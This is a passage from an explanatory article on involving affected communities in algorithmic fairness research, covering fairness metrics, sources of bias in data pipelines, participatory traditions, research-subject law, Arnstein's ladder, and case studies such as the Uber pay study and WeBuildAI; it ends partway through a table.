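# Involving affected communities in research on algorithmic fairness

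## What is participatory research on algorithmic fairness, and where does it come from?

In participatory research on algorithmic fairness, the people an algorithm affects help to run the study as well as supplying data for it. For example, Binns, Stein and colleagues spent two years working with Uber drivers in the UK and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to find out how Uber's pay algorithm was affecting drivers' earnings (*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, 2025). Drivers helped to choose the questions and to interpret the records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers.

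The drivers are an affected community, meaning people who share an identity, place or situation and bear the consequences of an algorithm, whether or not they use it. In a conventional study, they would be research subjects. Researchers would collect and analyse their information and make all the decisions. A participatory study makes at least some of them co-researchers, who share decisions about its question, method, analysis or conclusions. How much they decide varies widely between projects.

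### What "fairness" measures

The algorithms are mostly models that have learned from labelled examples. For example, a lender has records of past borrowers, each labelled "repaid" or "did not repay". A learning program finds patterns that connect income, credit history and so on with the label, and the resulting model predicts the label for new applicants. Some predictions will be wrong, and both the errors and the loans may be spread unevenly across groups. Algorithmic fairness is the study of that unevenness and of what to do about it.

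Deleting race or sex from the records does not solve the problem. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification*, many innocuous facts about a person correlate slightly with group membership, and a model with enough of these facts can infer what was deleted.

Two measures come up constantly. Write Ŷ = 1 when the model gives someone the favourable decision, Y = 1 when that person really has the quality the model is looking for (here, would repay), and A for the person's group. The selection rate of group *a* is the share of the group that gets the favourable decision:

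P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

The true positive rate is the share that gets it among those members of the group who would in fact repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

*Common fairness metrics*, a guide that accompanies the free software toolkit Fairlearn, uses the usual terms, "demographic parity" for equal selection rates across groups and "equal opportunity" for equal true positive rates.

A lender can have the same true positive rate for two groups but different selection rates. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 in the first but only 25 in the second would repay. If the lender approves 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second, all of whom would repay, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but the selection rates are 40% and 20%. To raise the second group's selection rate to 40%, the lender would have to approve at least 15 people who would default.

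Whether that is fairer depends on why one group has fewer good payers. If earlier lenders gave its members worse terms, the records still reflect that unfairness. Fairlearn therefore suggests demographic parity where the data contain known biases and equal opportunity where the historical labels are trustworthy. The people in the records may know more than the analyst about the history that determines which case applies.

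Binns and colleagues built their measures around what drivers wanted to know, instead of using either formula. Drivers wanted to know their pay per hour, Uber's cut of the fare, their unpaid waiting time, and whether they could still predict what a trip would pay.

### The data pipeline

People often blame unfair models on "biased data". In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) thought the phrase too broad to help anyone trying to fix a model, and traced harm to six sources between data collection and the use of the finished system. A later version lists seven, according to *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022). Participatory researchers also care about who chose the problem beforehand, and who interprets the results and who keeps the data afterwards. In this wider sense, the data pipeline has seven stages, and a fairly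 ordinary choice at any of them can change who bears the harm.

Choosing the problem includes choosing what the model should predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had it predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. But unequal access to care means less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

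The next step is collection, which involves choosing whom or what to sample. Suresh and Guttag note that about 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a dataset that researchers long used to train image-recognition models, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it were worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India.

More data can fix some problems, but not those that come from annotation, the labeling of data. If managers have rated women's job applications too low, a model trained on those ratings will too, however many women's applications are in the data. The instructions given to annotators also affect the labels. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 experiment in which Sap and colleagues told some annotators that a tweet's author might be writing in a dialect. Those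 annotators were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive. A moderation system trained on labels collected without that prompt learns to treat an ordinary way of speaking as abuse.

Analysis and modelling involve definitions, and the Uber study's estimates of hourly pay depended on how working time was defined. Uber counts a driver as working from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. The UK Employment Tribunal also counts the time a driver spends logged in and waiting. Binns and colleagues calculated that average pay for 2020–2024, before fuel, insurance and other costs, was £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 on the tribunal's. At the project's workshop, one driver looking at a graph of the two measures called the tribunal's "the real line".

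Evaluating a model requires someone to judge whether its output is good enough. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha et al., 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain Cook and Hawai'i. In the answer, Cook is welcomed, tensions grow, and the visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. The answer omits his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. It might well pass a line-by-line fact check but fail to satisfy a teacher in Hawai'i, where public schools must teach Hawaiian culture. The project brought together 22 such educators to design tools for checking AI output.

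Interpretation can hinge on something as dull as the choice of average. After Uber moved to "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, its mean cut stayed at 25%, as the company said. The median cut was 29%. Both figures are correct. On some trips Uber pays the driver more than the passenger paid, and those losses pull the mean down. Fewer than half the drivers, 46%, kept an average share of 75% or more. (The drivers were volunteers, 258 out of some 100,000 in the UK, and the study could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from other changes at the time.)

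The last stage of the pipeline is control of the data. Uber does not show drivers what each passenger paid and forbids them to ask. The study was possible only because drivers used their right under data protection law to demand their own records. Māori speakers in New Zealand had more control from the start. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how they recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language themselves, then declined to let companies have the data.

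### Three older traditions

Participatory research began outside computing. One form, participatory action research, combines studying a situation with trying to change it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, working in the United States in the 1940s, described it as a spiral of planning, acting and checking the results. He wanted social science to solve practical problems in groups and organisations. In Latin America the aims were more openly political. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire saw adult education as a way for poor people to analyse their own situation and change it. The Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda, who worked with peasant groups, urged researchers to treat such groups as full partners and to report results in a form the groups could use.

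Fairness research descends most directly from one branch of this work. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how American civic groups in the 1940s and 1950s surveyed race relations in their own communities, with training from researchers. The reason, according to a 1951 manual, was that "knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge." In the 1970s, community groups and local researchers ran large, federally sponsored audits of housing discrimination, in which real people went through the process of looking for a home. The results influenced federal policy. Later researchers increasingly sent out fictitious applications instead, which gave them tighter control and much larger samples. A handful of academics could run these studies without involving a community. Today people call almost any empirical study of an algorithm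 an "audit", and Vecchione and colleagues worry that the field has inherited the term without the community partnership.

Public health researchers developed their own version, community-based participatory research, for problems such as diabetes, asthma and HIV. Its practitioners want researchers and residents to share decisions throughout a project, from defining the problem to acting on the results. They aim to improve the community's health as well as publish, and they want the partnership to outlast the study.

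Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s and 1980s, when employers were introducing new technology. Its founders wanted what they called workplace democracy. In the "collective resource approach", researchers helped workers learn about the technology so that their unions could bargain over it. Large US companies took up participatory design in the same decades, but they involved office workers in designing office technology because this produced better products at lower cost. Birhane and colleagues note that it did not need to benefit the workers who took part.

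Participatory action research and its public-health relative, community-based participatory research, produce findings and action based on them. Participatory design produces a tool, or a way of organising work around one. A study can therefore conclude that nobody should build a system, whereas a design project usually assumes that somebody will. Fairness researchers borrow from both, sometimes within one project. Zhao and colleagues, for example, ran design workshops in what they describe as the ethos of community-based participatory research.

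### Why fairness researchers took it up

AI research largely missed these earlier waves. When the field turned to learning from large datasets, it needed many people, but as workers. More than 49,000 workers in 167 countries filtered and checked the images for ImageNet through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's piecework platform. According to Birhane and colleagues, the push for fuller participation came after harmful uses of machine learning in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring, where adjusting the algorithm left much of the problem unsolved.

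Some researchers were also uneasy about the quality of the fairness research itself. Blodgett and colleagues collected all 146 papers they could find on "bias" in natural language processing (software that handles human language) up to May 2020. They sorted the papers by the harm each gave as its motivation and the harm its technique addressed. In 16%, the motivation was vague or absent. Another 32% gave no apparent ethical reason for concern, and often cited the system's performance instead. Even papers with a clear motivation often did not explain what the harm was or who suffered it.

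The mismatch between motive and method was even greater for allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly. Thirty papers, or 21%, cited such harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. The rest of the thirty in effect addressed a different harm from the one they cited.

Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers draw on existing scholarship about language and social hierarchy, state explicitly what is harmful and to whom, and engage with the lived experience of affected communities, meaning what people know from going through something themselves. They added that technologists should rethink their power over those communities, since the usual technical fixes still leave technologists to decide whether a system should exist. Only the last recommendation calls for participation. A researcher could follow the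 other two using published work alone, so the survey gives stronger evidence that the field had a problem than that participation would solve it. The survey also covers only written text and predates today's chatbots, though Zhao and colleagues argue in 2026 that general-purpose auditing still often fails to accommodate local values and knowledge.

### Better results, or a right to a say

Advocates of participation give two kinds of reason for it, often together. One is that it produces better results, because people who live with a system know things about it that outsiders do not. In *Community-driven data science practices* (2026), mathematicians working on policing data describe meeting local organisers to learn what residents of Williamstown wanted to know. They soon realised that answering those questions took experience only community members had. The American companies of the 1970s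 also had this kind of reason. It treats participation as a means to better results, and researchers can test whether the results improve.

The other reason is that people have a right to a say in decisions that govern their lives, whether or not their participation improves the results. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Making the pay algorithm more accurate would not resolve that complaint. Birhane and colleagues write that people in a democracy are rights-holders, to whom decision-makers are accountable. They also hold that a participatory exercise run by a private company cannot replace democratic politics, so a research project may not be able to fully satisfy this right.

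The two reasons for involving communities, better results and their right to a say, usually favour the same project. They diverge when outsiders could do the work equally well alone, because involving the community would not improve the results but its members would still have a right to a say. They also diverge when a community decides to withhold its data or stop the study. Someone who wanted a better model will consider that a failure, while someone who started from the community's right to a say will see the community exercising that right.

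## What separates taking part from being studied?

### The research subject in law

Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, a living individual can become a "human subject" in two ways, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A researcher may get information about the person by dealing with them directly, such as in an interview or experiment, and then study it. Or the researcher may obtain, use or generate private information that identifies the person, such as a medical record. The rule formally covers research that federal agencies carry out, fund or regulate, but in practice virtually all American universities apply it to all their research on people, according to *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), a paper on the ethics of crowdsourcing in language research.

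The definition of a human subject does not depend on who makes decisions about the research. A benefit claimant who helps write a questionnaire and then answers it is both a co-researcher and a human subject, and still needs a subject's protections.

Those protections begin with an ethics committee, the institutional review board, which must approve most studies in advance. It has at least five members, including someone from outside the institution. The board checks that the risks to subjects are as low as sound research allows and reasonable given the likely benefits, and that researchers choose subjects fairly and protect their privacy. Researchers must normally tell each person the study's purpose, what will happen, the foreseeable risks and benefits, and how far the person's records will stay confidential. They must also say that the person can refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty.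 The rule gives subjects no say over the research question, the method or the conclusions, and no right to read a draft.

Individual consent also does little for people who never took part. Research can harm a whole group, including members who were not in the study, as *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* points out in a discussion of cancer trials in Africa. This usually happens when a finding feeds a stereotype. An ethics specialist quoted in *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* noted that people may not realise their group membership matters even when nobody reveals their identity. Suppose a study reports that claimants in one neighbourhood misstate their income more often than others. Officials may then investigate a claimant there who has never heard of the study, and anonymity in the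 published results will not prevent this. *Apropos Data Sharing* argues that protecting groups has become crucial because data collection now often picks out categories of people instead of individuals.

The Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the Common Rule, acknowledged group harm. But under the rule, review boards "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying the knowledge a study produces, including effects on public policy, which are often the main purpose of fairness research.

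Much research on algorithms never reaches a review board. *ESR* (2021), which proposes a separate review of the risks AI projects pose to society, explains that boards generally consider studies of algorithms, rather than of human behaviour, to be outside their remit. A team that tests a fraud-detection model on records with all identifying details removed has no human subjects, even though every record came from a person.

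Benefit claimants can have even less protection than other subjects. HHS's version of the rule exempts a study of public benefit programmes if a federal agency runs or supports the study and lists it publicly before it begins. For studies of state and local programmes, a board can waive consent if the research could not practicably be done otherwise.

Some communities have added their own safeguards. The Common Rule leaves in force tribal laws that give research subjects extra protection, and *Ethical use of big data for healthy communities and a strong nation* describes US communities that set up representative committees to review projects from the community's point of view. In 2024 the World Medical Association replaced "subjects" with "participants" throughout the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of principles for medical research, and called for meaningful engagement with participants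 and their communities before, during and after a study. The UK's Health Research Authority, in *World Medical Association announces adoption of the 2024 Revision*, describes this as recognising participants as partners. This is a real change of attitude, but the call for engagement does not specify who makes decisions about a study.

### Arnstein's ladder

American city planners had the same trouble with the word "participation" in the 1960s. Federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods required participation, and officials used the word for almost anything. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked these practices on eight rungs by how far citizens could determine the result.

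She called the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, "nonparticipation". In her example of manipulation, officials collected residents' signatures for a neighbourhood centre without telling them that it would cost $2 million a year and only refer them to existing agencies across town. Critics of AI projects now call similar practices "participation-washing". In her example of therapy, a father complained to a local anti-poverty board after a hospital doctor sent his sick baby home and the baby died. The board invited him to child-care sessions instead of investigating the hospital.

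The next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of "tokenism". People can hear and speak, but they cannot make anyone act on what they say. Placation might mean giving a few hand-picked residents seats on a board where officials can outvote them.

On Arnstein's ladder, citizens have real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Philadelphia residents negotiated a partnership that gave them five of the eleven seats on a policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their organisation and its staff, and the right to review plans before the city council saw them. Residents of one New Haven neighbourhood got a majority, eleven of twenty-one seats, which Arnstein classed as delegated power. No city in Model Cities, the main programme she studied, reached citizen control, because the council always had final approval. Only about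 fifteen of the first seventy-five cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from residents.

Surveys belong on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation. One woman told Arnstein that "nothing ever happens with those damned questions", except that the surveyor earned a wage and her own washing did not get done. Arnstein also doubted what such surveys measured. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers did not know what else they could ask for. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. A survey about an algorithm can go wrong in the same way, since claimants may ask for a clearer letter only because nobody has told them that the agency could stop using the model.

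Consultation can still change a decision. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents replied that the shops also gave credit and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. The residents had no way to force this change, so it depended on the planners choosing to listen.

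Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was crude, because real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

### Four questions and four modes

Researchers can share some decisions with a community and keep others, so a single rung on a ladder of participation can't fully describe a project. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a grid, based on a comparison of nine traditions of participation, from Scandinavian design to the mathematics of voting. The grid crosses four questions about a project with four modes of participation, which differ in how much say people have.

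In the consult mode, people express preferences, for instance by ranking policies. In the include mode, they discuss options that somebody else drew up, while in the collaborate mode they help create the options. In the own mode, they decide both the outcome and how decisions are made. Delgado and colleagues compare this mode to Arnstein's citizen control. One of their examples is a community that works out a study's questions and methods together with researchers.

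The four questions are:

- Why is participation needed? The answer may be that it gives better results or that people have a right to it, and "better" can mean better for the organisers, who may want profit or legitimacy. At the consult end, the aim is usually to improve a product for its users. At the own end, people shape what the system is for.
- What is on the table? When experts write a list of policies and people rank them, someone whose preferred policy is missing cannot say so. In participatory action research, the design of the whole project can be open to discussion.
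- Who is involved? Project leaders may choose whoever is easy to reach, draw a random sample, or build a relationship with a community that then helps to pick its own representatives.
- What form does participation take? It can be a single poll, a series of discussions or a long collaboration. The form matters because people change their minds. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues about participants in a project on allocating resources. They might begin by wanting resources near their own homes, then start to wonder about poverty and income elsewhere as they compared cases.

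Who is involved is an especially awkward question for fairness research, because an affected community often consists of people whom a system affects indirectly. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine-learning projects. These organisers typically gave priority to a system's intended users, such as doctors with a diagnostic tool, and often had difficulty involving those it affects indirectly, such as the doctors' patients.

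A project can be in a different mode for each question. Imagine a company that lets a union choose its own delegates and meets them every month, but asks them only about the wording of a screen that explains pay. The union owns the choice of who takes part, yet the company merely consults it on what is on the table. Calling the project "participatory" would be accurate and not very informative. (Most of the AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed were largely consultative.)

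How far participation can go also depends on its purpose. Birhane and colleagues distinguish three purposes, which can overlap. One is to improve an algorithm's performance. People label or clean data in roles that the developers have fixed, often without seeing the larger system. In one project, researchers hired young people once involved with gangs to interpret tweets from that setting. Local knowledge like theirs can make a model more accurate, but the people concerned do not always benefit, as when a system built to target refugees becomes better at recognising them.

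Another purpose of participation is to improve the design process, through focus groups, user studies or joint design work. Participants may change a product substantially, and both they and the company may benefit, but the company decides whether the product should exist.

The remaining purpose is what Birhane and colleagues call collective exploration. A community organises the work around its own needs and can drop it if it conflicts with them. Māori speakers, for example, built a collection of recordings and kept companies from getting it. This is rare in AI. It takes time and money, and it fits badly with the field's emphasis on efficiency, novelty and record scores. Purpose and mode are separate ideas, but they constrain each other, because people can hardly own a project whose purpose somebody else has already fixed.

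### A test for participation

Published papers often make it hard to tell how people took part in the research. Hughes and Duffy (2018), in *Public involvement in health and social sciences research*, describe a search for participatory research that found 86 results, of which only ten gave specific details of how people took part and what difference it made.

Birhane and colleagues offer seventeen questions for people who are planning a project. For someone reading a finished study, five will usually do.

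1. Who set the question? If the researchers arrived with a funded proposal, they had probably already made the most important decision.
2. What could participants change? Look for something that came out differently because of them. Hughes and Duffy describe a trial that compared two versions of an information sheet for research volunteers. Of those who read the researchers' version, 15% understood all of it. After members of the public had suggested changes, 66% did. That is a large improvement, but to a leaflet.
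3. Who saw the data and the draft findings? People who first see the results in print cannot correct them.
4. Who got paid and credited? Without pay, people with little money may be unable to take part. But pay is no proof of influence. Arnstein noted that officials could hire residents on any rung of the ladder, and that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to silence them.
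5. Who could stop the project? Any subject can walk away, and the study carries on without them. In a case that Hughes and Duffy cite, researchers abandoned a planned funding bid because stroke survivors and carers did not support the idea. The survivors and carers had only a consulting role, so the researchers could have gone ahead.

Pay, credit and access to the data make participation fairer and better informed, but people become co-researchers only by sharing decisions. Whether they can help choose the research question, change the study and stop it should therefore count most in judging their role.

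### One survey, three ways

Suppose a state agency uses a model to flag benefit claims for fraud investigation, and a university team plans to survey 200 claimants whose claims were flagged. The study could take three forms. In the first, all 200 claimants are only subjects. In the second, twelve of them also advise the team. In the third, a claimants' organisation chooses the twelve, and they make every major decision jointly with the team.

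| Stage | Claimants as subjects | Twelve as consultants | Twelve as co-researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The team asks how satisfied claimants are with investigations. | The team keeps its question and adds one about delays at the twelve's suggestion. | The twelve and the team ask how many people lost money they were entitled to. |
| Collecting data | The team emails an online form. | The twelve point out confusing questions, and the team rewrites them. | They add paper and telephone versions, and the twelve conduct some interviews. |
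| Labelling answers | The team labels "I stopped claiming" as "case closed". | The twelve comment on the team's list of labels. | They write the labels together and add "gave up". |
| Analysis | The team measures the time from flag to decision. | The twelve ask for missed payments as well, and the team decides. | They measure from the first missed payment to the day the money arrives. |
| Evaluating the model | The team counts a flag as correct if investigators found any overpayment. | The twelve object that the agency caused some overpayments, and the team mentions this as a limitation. | They count overpayments that the agency caused separately. |
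| Interpretation | The team reads a low number of complaints as satisfaction. | The twelve comment on a summary before publication. | They ask whether people kept quiet for fear of losing benefits, and report any disagreement. |
| Control of data | The university stores the answers and decides who may reuse them. | The team tells the twelve its plans. | A joint committee decides, and can refuse the agency. |

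The consultants have plenty of good ideas, and a sympathetic team might accept them all. The second and third versions could then produce much the same report, but they would differ in a dispute. If the agency threatened to withdraw its cooperation unless the team dropped the figures on lost money, the team in the second version could give way over the consultants' objections, while in the third it would need the co-researchers' agreement.

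In the third version, 188 people still only answer questions. Their consent and confidentiality matter as much as before, perhaps more, because some of the twelve may know them. A shared background can also influence the answers. Hughes and Duffy describe a study of older people's moves between care services in which 22 service users and carers worked as co-researchers. The co-researchers thought interviewees opened up more to people like themselves, but some academics worried that the interviewers looked for experiences that matched their own. Both effects are plausible, and a team could check for them by having co-researchers and outsiders interview similar people and comparing the answers.

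### Hard cases

Paid annotators are neither subjects nor partners. Under the Common Rule, a subject is someone *about whom* a researcher gathers information. A worker who marks a stranger's post as hateful provides information about the post. Birhane and colleagues note that the crowdworkers behind datasets such as ImageNet often lack the protections that research participants normally have. These workers usually fail the test for participation too, because they do not choose the question or the labels and cannot stop the project. They are workers, so the obvious questions are about their wages and conditions. The same people become subjects if the researchers study the annotators themselves. Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on annotators when they told some of them about a tweet's dialect and compared their labels with those of other annotators.

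People whose social media posts end up in a training set have an even weaker claim to be taking part because, according to Birhane and colleagues, people can't participate without knowing that they are.

Being interviewed is sometimes the right role. Someone whom an agency wrongly accused of fraud may be willing to tell their story once but not want to spend a year reading other people's. If the agency will decide the model's future in six weeks, a quick set of interviews may do more for claimants than a partnership whose members are still negotiating its terms by then. Participation also takes time. Arnstein cites a government study of residents who were attending three to five meetings a week and still did not know their basic rights in the programme.

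People sometimes turn down larger roles. Hughes and Duffy summarise a study of drug problems in three communities that service users were meant to lead. The service users asked the researchers to keep overall management, and instead helped to recruit participants, run focus groups and analyse the findings. In another project, young people who had grown up in care chose at each stage how much to do.

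People can take many roles between a two-hour workshop and a full-time job, and researchers can ask them which one they want. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean people coming to the office and making every decision with the practitioner, leaving them without "a life to live". Delgado and colleagues call that a straw man. The argument is also convenient for researchers, who save time too when participants do less.

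Delgado and colleagues offer their grid as a way to describe projects, and do not claim that community ownership suits every one. They want researchers to state at the start how much authority participants will have. Some of the traditions they draw on go further, holding that people have full power only when they control both the decision and the process for reaching it. Health researchers disagree along similar lines. According to Hughes and Duffy, advocates of research led by service users consider it the most effective way to bring about change. Critics of ladder models argue that ranking projects by power neglects relationships and results, and can exclude the most vulnerable people.

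The critics are right that a smaller role can serve someone better, which is a reason to let people choose their own role rather than have researchers choose it for them. If participation is a right, a community that decides only to advise on a study it could have led has exercised that right, but one that was never offered the choice has not. Delgado and colleagues reject the idea that any participation is better than none, because a token exercise can take the place of a more serious one.

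## Who decides what counts as unfair?

Even a lender who knew exactly who would repay would have to choose between the two fairness measures. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would repay it. If the lender approves only those 70 people, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, but the approval rates are 50% and 20%.

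To make the approval rates equal while lending to the same number of people, the lender has to approve 35 in each group. That means refusing 15 people in the first group who would have repaid, and approving 15 in the second who will default.

| | Approve everyone who would repay | Approve 35% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 50% and 20% | 35% and 35% |
| True positive rates | 100% and 100% | 70% and 100% |
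| Good applicants refused | 0 | 15, all in the first group |
| Borrowers who default | 0 | 15, all in the second group |

Any other shared rate between 20% and 50% also produces 30 mistakes, in a different mix. At 20%, the lender refuses 30 good applicants in the first group and nobody defaults. At 50%, every good applicant gets a loan, but 30 people in the second group default. No calculation can show which mix is fairest, or whether equal approval rates are worth 30 mistakes. The answer depends partly on how bad a refusal is compared with a default, and people who have gone through either know more about that than most statisticians.

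Developers can try to make a system fair and still miss what matters to the people it affects. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software for setting school start times in Boston. Its developers had tried to reduce racial disparities, but residents objected and the city never adopted it, because the developers had overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. The paper also cites research on dividing up tasks, in which some groups thought random assignment was fairest, while others wanted to consider everyone's preferences or how long each task took.

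### Drawing the causes of a problem

The loan table shows a single moment, but loans affect later loans. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue that developers often miss such effects because they rely on their own unspoken theories of cause and effect. Their example is the health algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Its developers assumed that sicker patients would already have cost more. Martin and colleagues think Black patients could probably have corrected them.

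One proposal is community-based system dynamics, in which people who live with a problem learn to draw its causes as a diagram. Each arrow links a cause to an effect, with a plus sign if the two rise and fall together and a minus sign if one falls as the other rises. In a diagram of lending, for example, payments raise a group's average credit score (plus) and defaults lower it (minus). A higher average score brings the group more loans, and so more borrowers.

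The arrows form two loops. In one, more borrowers make more payments, which raise the score and lead to more loans. In the other, more borrowers default, which lowers the score and reduces lending.

If the lender approves 35 people in each group, the second group gets 15 extra defaults. Its average score falls and its members find it harder to borrow next time, so the policy could hurt the people it was meant to help. But a resident looking at the diagram might add an arrow from high interest rates to defaults. If that arrow is right, some of the 15 would have repaid a cheaper loan, and the lender could change the terms as well as the approval rates.

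A group can then turn its drawing into a simulation. It needs numbers for each quantity that builds up over time, such as the number of borrowers, and for whatever increases or reduces that quantity. It also has to decide what the model leaves out. In Martin and colleagues' version, people who default leave the model and have no further effect on it. Anyone who has lived with a bad credit record might want to change that.

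The aim is for residents to be able to build such models themselves, not only to be interviewed. A companion paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), adds that residents should be able to "define and negotiate together what fairness means".

Martin and colleagues reported no trial on an algorithm, so their claim about the health algorithm is plausible but untested. Their evidence comes from fields such as food supply and mental health. More recently, *Engaging communities, modeling systems* describes similar work on maternal health with Black women in Texas, but the organisers had not yet put numbers into their models. *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems* warns that the method can take a lot of time and money and end in a model that nobody can act on.

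### Letting models vote

Lee and colleagues built a working algorithm. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff dispatchers decided which organisation got each donation, sometimes handling more than 100 a day, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers a long drive, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest organisation may not be the neediest.

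The researchers asked staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations how to make this trade-off. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed on eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. From the answers, a program estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. If *x* stands for an organisation's values on the eight factors and βᵢ for participant *i*'s weights, the organisation's score is

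μᵢ(x) = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + … + βᵢ₈x₈

Participants could also write a scoring rule directly, then choose whether that rule or the trained model represented them better. Of the 15 who reached this choice, ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rule.

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* organisations, the one ranked *k*th gets *m* − *k* points. Suppose one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 2 + 0 points, B gets 1 + 2 and C gets 0 + 1, so B wins. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

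The votes were unequal because all but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members shared the 46%, so each had about 15% of the votes, while each of the eight recipient organisations had 3%.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The bottom half of recipient organisations got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These are good results, but the algorithm was compared with busy dispatchers, who tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. Experts working alone might have written an algorithm that did as well, and a random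 draw would have spread the donations even more evenly, though without favouring poorer areas. The system was not yet in use.

Participants learned from seeing one another's models. One staff member had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that many did not. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight staff gave to poverty.

The people who eat the food had no model of their own. Staff of the recipient organisations stood in for them, because the researchers reasoned that these people rarely knew how the food had reached them, and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Nearly all the participants were white.

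*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the voting method as one way to govern AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, though the systems tested in the paper did not include a vote.

### A toolkit for campaigners

412 Food Rescue invited others to shape an algorithm it wanted, but campaigners more often face a system that a government has chosen without them. A 2017 Seattle law requires the city to list its surveillance technologies and report on their effects, with input from community representatives. The staff who carried out the law did not think any of them were algorithmic, although some of the technologies used machine learning to read text or recognise faces.

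In *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, Katell, Young and colleagues (2019) describe setting out to write a guide for officials. Their main partner, a civil rights organisation, persuaded them to write for community organisers instead. The partners also asked to take part throughout the project, not only in the review panels the team had planned for the end.

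In June 2019 organisers explained how they worked, and the team designed the toolkit for the period when the public can comment on a technology. In July the organisers found the drafts too technical, so the team cut back on machine-learning concepts and added questions such as whether operators learn how accurate the system is. In August three panels of people from communities harmed by surveillance pointed out what made the toolkit hard to use, and the team shortened it.

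The resulting toolkit has a flowchart for spotting an algorithm, a list of questions for officials, and an online demonstration of facial recognition. The flowchart helps with devices such as number-plate readers, which look like cameras but contain software that matches plates against a list. Some of these devices ignore which state issued the plate, so police could mistake a driver from Arizona for one from Pennsylvania.

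The demonstration shows a facial recognition system working less well on darker skin, which suggests that the remedy is a more accurate system. This worried the demonstration's makers, who thought that even perfectly accurate facial recognition might have no place in a democracy. They added case studies and quotations to make that point. Neither measure in the loan example allows for the possibility that a system should not be used at all.

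Participants changed the toolkit's audience, content and length, which is more influence than many projects can document. Katell and colleagues do not report that the toolkit changed any city's decision.

### Criteria people write for themselves

Most studies of what the public considers fair have asked people to choose among experts' measures or among models. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let people write their own measures. They recruited 18 people without AI training and showed them a simple model, built from 1,000 German records, that rated people's credit as good or bad. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first said what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight standard measures as examples and helped each person turn their idea into something a computer could check. The participants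 produced 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
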